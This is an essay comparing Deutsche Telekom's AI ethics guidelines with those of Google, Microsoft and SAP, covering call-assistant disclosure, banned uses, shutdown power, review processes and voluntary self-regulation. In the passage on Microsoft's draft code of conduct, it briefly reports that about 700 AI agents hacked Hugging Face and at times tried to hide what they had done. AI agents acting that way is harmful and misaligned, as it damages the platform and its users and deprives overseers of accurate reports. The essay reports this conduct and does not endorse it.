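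Deleting data to protect privacy can make an AI's work harder to check. Deutsche Telekom (2026) announced Voice AI Notes Mobile for business customers from 5 October 2026. The service records a phone call, transcribes it and uses a model from the French company Mistral AI to summarise it. Deutsche Telekom runs the service in its own cloud and deletes the recording, the transcript and the summary after sending the summary to the customer. This protects the people on the call, but if the summary contains the wrong price, they can no longer check it against what they said.

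### Telling people that they face an AI

The company now promises more than guideline 4 requires for AI that joins a phone call. Voice AI Notes Mobile plays an announcement to everyone on the line. The Magenta AI Call Assistant, developed with the voice AI company ElevenLabs, can translate a conversation, summarise it and answer questions. Fulde writes in *Deutsche Telekom reimagines phone calls with AI embedded in the network* that customers must opt in and that all participants receive a notice when the assistant is active. The notice therefore also reaches people who aren't Telekom customers.

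Fulde adds that the company neither stores nor analyses any conversation before activation. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that customers start the assistant by saying "Hey Magenta" during the call, which requires software to listen for those words. The software may only match sounds and discard them immediately, but that is still a form of analysis, and the other person on the call may not have opted in. Fulde doesn't explain how or where the detection happens. Business customers can start Voice AI Notes Mobile by pressing #24, which doesn't require software to listen for a phrase.

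The announcements contain only the company's own claims. In June 2026, Deutsche Telekom's *A New Era of Voice* still listed the Call Assistant as "coming soon", so outsiders had had little chance to test it.

Disclosure is harder to judge on the customer service lines. The Decoder's *Deutsche Telekom puts Elevenlabs AI on the phone to handle customer calls* describes plans for realistic-sounding AI voices that customers can reach around the clock. Sheth said that AI agents are replacing the company's phone menus and that callers in some countries no longer reach one. Callers cannot see a label, so an agent has to say that it is an AI. Anyone could call the hotline to check whether agents do this, but no independent test has come to light.

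Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Act has also required companies to tell people, in certain cases, that they are interacting with an AI. Where the law applies, disclosure is no longer evidence that the voluntary guideline works, so better evidence would have to come from earlier products. One of these is "Bonni", a chatbot on the website of the basketball club Telekom Baskets Bonn. In the greeting that T Cloud Public quotes, Bonni introduces itself as the club's mascot and offers to answer questions, without mentioning AI. A strict reading of guideline 4 would call for a plainer introduction, at least if the guideline applies to bots that the company supplies to others. However, few fans would mistake a mascot for a member of staff, and the page may carry an AI label elsewhere.

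News outlets have reported no privacy complaints about the Call Assistant, so there is no company reply to assess. The lack of reports is only slightly reassuring, because the product is very new and the press often doesn't cover complaints to data protection authorities.

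## Reception, and comparison with Google, Microsoft and SAP

Google, Microsoft and the German software company SAP also published AI principles in 2018. Microsoft was the first of the three, in January, with six principles in *The Future Computed* (2018): fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. It had a first draft in 2016, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Google followed on 7 June, about two months after Deutsche Telekom presented its AI guidelines to an expert panel. *AI at Google* listed seven objectives and four kinds of AI that the company would not develop. SAP published seven guiding principles on 18 September.

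SAP now describes itself as the first European technology firm to publish AI ethics principles and form an outside advisory panel. It may have been the first to do both, but Deutsche Telekom had presented its guidelines five months earlier.

The table compares the principles as they stood in 2018, along with the reviews that the companies set up or announced to apply them.

| | Deutsche Telekom | Google | Microsoft | SAP |
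|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the document | Self-driving cars, and how much a machine should decide | Staff protests over a military contract | General questions about responsible use, rules and jobs | AI's effects on people and customers; a wish to go beyond the law |
| Banned uses | No list | Weapons, some surveillance, two broader categories | None among the six principles | No list; will try to prevent "inappropriate use" |
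| Fairness | "Fair" in the English version only; removal of biased data | Avoid unjust effects, with a list of sensitive characteristics | One of the six principles | Reduce bias through better data, methods and more diverse teams |
| Disclosure to users | Customers learn when they are dealing with an AI | Notice and consent on privacy | Transparency in general | Customers learn what a system can and cannot do |
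| Power to stop a system | Can stop its systems at any time | "Appropriate human direction and control" | None among the six principles | Customers control deployment |
| Jobs | Excluded | Not mentioned | Raised as a question | Raised as a question for society |
| Who reviews products | Existing security review and product board | Nobody named | Internal advisory committee, then being formed | Steering committee of executives advises teams |
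| Outside advisers | One panel discussion | No panel | General call to work with outsiders | Standing advisory panel |
| Published reporting | None promised; CDR reports since 2022 | None promised | Yearly reports, begun later | None promised |

Saudi Gazette's *SAP issues ethics code for artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that SAP wanted to prevent AI from displacing workers, but SAP's text only lists questions for society to discuss, such as how to prepare students and workers for an AI economy. None of the four sets of principles protects jobs, though Deutsche Telekom was the most explicit about leaving the subject out.

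### Banned uses and the power to stop a system

Google's list of banned uses came out of a conflict with its own staff. Under Project Maven, Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its principles within days.

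Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, accepted that the list meant Google would not pursue certain types of government contracts. But the list had gaps. Google would still build a technology with a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". The ban on weapons extended to other technologies only if their main purpose or implementation was to cause injury or "directly facilitate" it. This might not have covered Project Maven, since software that analyses video doesn't injure anyone by itself. Google also kept its other military work, including cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

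Deutsche Telekom has no such list. A ban on weapons would probably have little effect on a phone company's business, but the effect of a ban on surveillance is less clear, because a mobile operator knows roughly where its customers' phones are. Guideline 5 rules out processing personal data without legal permission, so the company's reviewers would have to decide whether to allow a use that is legal but intrusive.

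On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). They mention international law and human rights only as standards these measures should align with, alongside users' goals, whereas the 2018 text had ruled out any technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights.

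Deutsche Telekom made the firmest promises of the four companies on shutdown and disclosure. Customers can check whether it tells them they are talking to a chatbot, whereas Google decides for itself how much control is "appropriate". The companies' businesses partly explain the difference. SAP mostly sells software that other firms use in their own operations, so it makes sense for SAP to promise them control, while Deutsche Telekom runs its own customer service and can switch off a bot itself.

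Microsoft has since gone further on shutdown in a draft code of conduct dated 14 September 2026. The code would require the company's own AI models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). In July, about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called a warning shot.

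Guideline 7 deals with a simpler problem, because it assumes a system won't interfere when someone stops it. Deutsche Telekom buys many of its language models from others, so it cannot train this behaviour into them as Microsoft plans to. It can choose suppliers who do, and it can limit what each agent can access, as it says it already does. Microsoft's code has no track record yet either. Suleyman said the company would use it to train models only after six weeks of public comment, which ended in late October.

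### Who reviews the products

SAP set up new bodies both inside and outside the company, almost the opposite of Deutsche Telekom's arrangement. Nine senior leaders on its steering committee wrote the principles. When SAP announced the outside panel, the first five members included a theologian, a professor of information science and Henning Kagermann. Kagermann had been SAP's chief executive, so he knew the business well but was hardly an outsider. SAP didn't mention this in the announcement and introduced him as chairman of the trustees of acatech, the German academy of engineering.

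The panel's role seems to have shrunk since 2018, when SAP said the panel would "ensure the adoption of the principles". SAP now describes the panel's members as external experts who provide independent feedback, while the internal steering committee approves high-risk uses. The committee's eleven current members include the data protection officer and the chief audit executive, but also the chief revenue officer for SAP's AI business, who has an interest in approving products.

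SAP's clearest advantage over Deutsche Telekom is that it published what happens when a review can't resolve an ethical problem. In its first *Global AI Ethics Policy*, SAP (2022) told employees with doubts about a use of AI to raise them with their own unit, and then with an AI Ethics Office, which would convene the steering committee. If the committee couldn't decide, the case could go to a council of senior leaders, and the Executive Board could make the final decision on cases that mattered for the whole company. If nobody could find an ethically acceptable trade-off, the work "shall not proceed in that form". Deutsche Telekom has published no equivalent rule for its Digital Ethics Assessment.

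The 2022 policy also added bans, missing from SAP's principles, on surveillance that targets people to abuse their human rights, on deceiving or unfairly manipulating people, and on undermining democratic elections. SAP also required chatbots to be identifiable as AI and not to encourage users to become attached to them.

Version 3.0 of SAP's policy, in force since 15 June 2026, has ten principles adapted from a UNESCO recommendation. The policy covers suppliers' AI that SAP builds into its products, resells or uses internally, so its scope is wider than that of Deutsche Telekom's guideline 6. Customers remain "solely responsible" for using the systems lawfully and as intended. The ten principles have also replaced the original seven in SAP's "Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence" (SAP, 2018), which has kept its title.

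According to the *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2023; last updated May 2026), every use of AI at SAP must now undergo an impact assessment at the start of development. Deutsche Telekom similarly requires all AI systems to undergo its Digital Ethics Assessment. Processing personal data is one of the criteria that make a use high-risk at SAP. Taken literally, this criterion would send much of SAP's personnel and payroll software to a committee of senior managers, so either the committee has a heavy workload or many of its reviews are short.

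Microsoft also built a separate structure. Its *AI is built on trust* announced that the company was forming an internal committee to help ensure that products followed its six principles. Microsoft turned the principles into detailed requirements in its Responsible AI Standard, first written in 2019 and revised in 2022. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes another rebuild of the standard, involving more than 80 employees from over 30 teams. The new version has separate chapters for developing AI and for deploying it, including AI bought from others. Some requirements apply to every product, and others only to particular cases such as AI agents.

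Under this system, employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and a tool directs them to the requirements that apply. Deutsche Telekom's PSA sorts in a similar way, but by security risk. Microsoft's extra review for "Sensitive Uses" instead applies if a system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights.

Microsoft also publishes figures on its reviews. From July 2025 to June 2026 it handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Since 2019 teams have submitted over 1,900 Sensitive Uses cases. Because these figures count reviews rather than refusals, they are evidence that the process is in regular use but give little indication of how strict it is. Deutsche Telekom has published no comparable figure for its reviews.

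SAP has a different kind of outside check, certification under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The certification is more relevant to AI ethics than the security and privacy certificates behind the PSA, though it covers how a company manages its systems and doesn't guarantee that a given product is fair.

### The European Commission's seven requirements

Wisselink claims that Deutsche Telekom "implemented almost all" of the European Commission's principles for trustworthy AI in its guidelines in 2018. The guidelines date from that spring, but the Commission's expert group, which included SAP's head of machine learning, published its first draft of the principles only in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019. At most the guidelines anticipated the principles, which would be more to the company's credit. Wisselink summarises seven requirements, and the nine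 guidelines match some of them much better than others.

Telekom's guidelines match those of the Commission's group best on accountability and privacy. The group wanted companies to settle responsibility for a system before and after it goes into use, and guideline 1 covers much of this. Guideline 5 covers privacy, and guideline 7 adds rules on data quality.

Guideline 7 also covers human oversight well by letting people stop a system, but this only helps if someone notices a problem. Wisselink cites an Ernst & Young survey in which about a quarter of Germans, and around 30 percent of people worldwide, did not check the results AI gave them. None of the guidelines deals with this habit.

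Transparency and technical robustness are partial matches. According to Wisselink's summary, people should be able to trace and explain systems "at all times", including the business model behind them. Deutsche Telekom promised only to tell customers how it uses their data and to take great care to prevent black boxes. For robustness, guideline 6 requires risk analysis and disaster scenarios, but the company set no standard for how reliably a system must work when conditions change.

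The guidelines poorly match the requirement on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. It calls for involving everyone affected throughout a system's life and giving them equal access, and none of the nine guidelines commits Deutsche Telekom to either. The guidelines provide for removing biased data, but the word "fair" appears only in the English version, and the explicit duty to follow anti-discrimination law came from the professional ethics guide for developers. Google was clearer in the same year, stating that its AI should not affect people unjustly on the basis of race, gender, income, disability and other characteristics.

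The guidelines only partly cover the last requirement, social and environmental well-being. In guideline 9, Deutsche Telekom promises to spread knowledge about AI, which is a social benefit, but the preamble excludes effects on the company's own jobs. The guidelines don't mention the environment, and the company's separate principles for green AI came later, in September 2024. Wisselink's "almost all" is therefore too generous. The guidelines covered most of the requirements at least in part, and Wisselink doesn't say which ones they missed.

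### Press, industry and Ethisphere

Journalists doubted Google's principles from the first day. Kelleher's headline called them a "vague pledge", and CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai had not said how Google would be accountable for following them, beyond making them public. The same objection applies to Deutsche Telekom's booklet, which names no outside auditor or penalty. No comparable press criticism naming Deutsche Telekom, or campaign against its guidelines, has come to light. This is weak evidence of approval, because the company had no military contract or staff revolt to draw reporters' attention.

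A German industry paper from the same period gives one reason to be suspicious of voluntary rules in general. In its *Guidelines for the Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the internet industry association eco argued that "ex-ante regulations should be avoided", meaning rules that companies must satisfy before they can offer a product. It suggested that industry initiatives could set a good example and so counteract such regulation. The paper doesn't mention Deutsche Telekom and is no evidence of the company's motives, but it shows that part of the industry openly saw self-regulation as a way to avoid legislation. The EU AI Act nevertheless imposes ex-ante duties on high-risk systems.

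The warmest praise came from Ethisphere, which had already given Deutsche Telekom an award. It called the company a leader in AI ethics and said that its commitment to ethics had contributed significantly to its brand value. The evidence for the brand claim is a ranking that put Deutsche Telekom among the world's 25 most valuable brands. The ranking doesn't show how much of that value came from ethics rather than advertising, network quality or the success of T-Mobile US. Ethisphere's article is useful mainly as a record of Mackert's reasoning, since it quotes no critic and describes no independent test.

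### Whether voluntary principles bind

After Google's reversal, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, accused the company of breaking a promise and replacing it with vague language that could allow military and surveillance uses. Google had left itself room to change the pledge. Its 2018 text announced "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time" and did not require anyone outside the company to agree to changes. Google's management dropped the pledge after less than seven years.

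Deutsche Telekom's best answer to this kind of doubt comes from Mackert, who told Ethisphere, "I implemented everything in existing procedures," although she wasn't replying to a particular critic. On this view, it matters little that the guidelines are short and general, because they are promises and the reviews cover the details.

This answers the charge of vagueness well, because a developer can ignore a principle more easily than a review that a product must pass before launch. Microsoft's history also supports this, since the company has kept its six principles since 2018 while repeatedly rewriting the requirements under them. It answers concerns about enforcement less well. Deutsche Telekom writes the procedures, carries them out and can change them, so they bind its staff much more than they bind its management.

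Many large companies have no written AI policy. Lombana Diaz and Welsch cite an assessment of 2,972 companies, apparently by the Thomson Reuters Foundation with UNESCO, in which only 12.4 percent had a policy to ensure human oversight of AI. SAP has an interest in quoting the figure because it has such a policy, and having a policy doesn't prove that a company follows it. But by that standard, Deutsche Telekom's combination of published guidelines and compulsory reviews is well beyond the norm.

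To bind a company's management, someone outside management must be able to impose consequences on it. The EU AI Act now does this for the matters it covers, and the works council can do it for some systems that affect employees. Mackert hoped that investors would eventually do it too. She asked several rating agencies about digital ethics and was surprised to learn that they did not consider whether a company had a digital ethics strategy when setting credit ratings. If a lapse in AI ethics made borrowing more expensive, the finance department would have its own reason to care about the guidelines.

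Precise promises also make it easier for outsiders to notice when a company backs down. Google's list was specific enough for EPIC to object the day after Google removed it. Deutsche Telekom has kept its nine guidelines online for years, but it now applies them mostly through an assessment whose questions and results it doesn't publish. If the company made that assessment easier to pass, outsiders couldn't tell from reading the guidelines.
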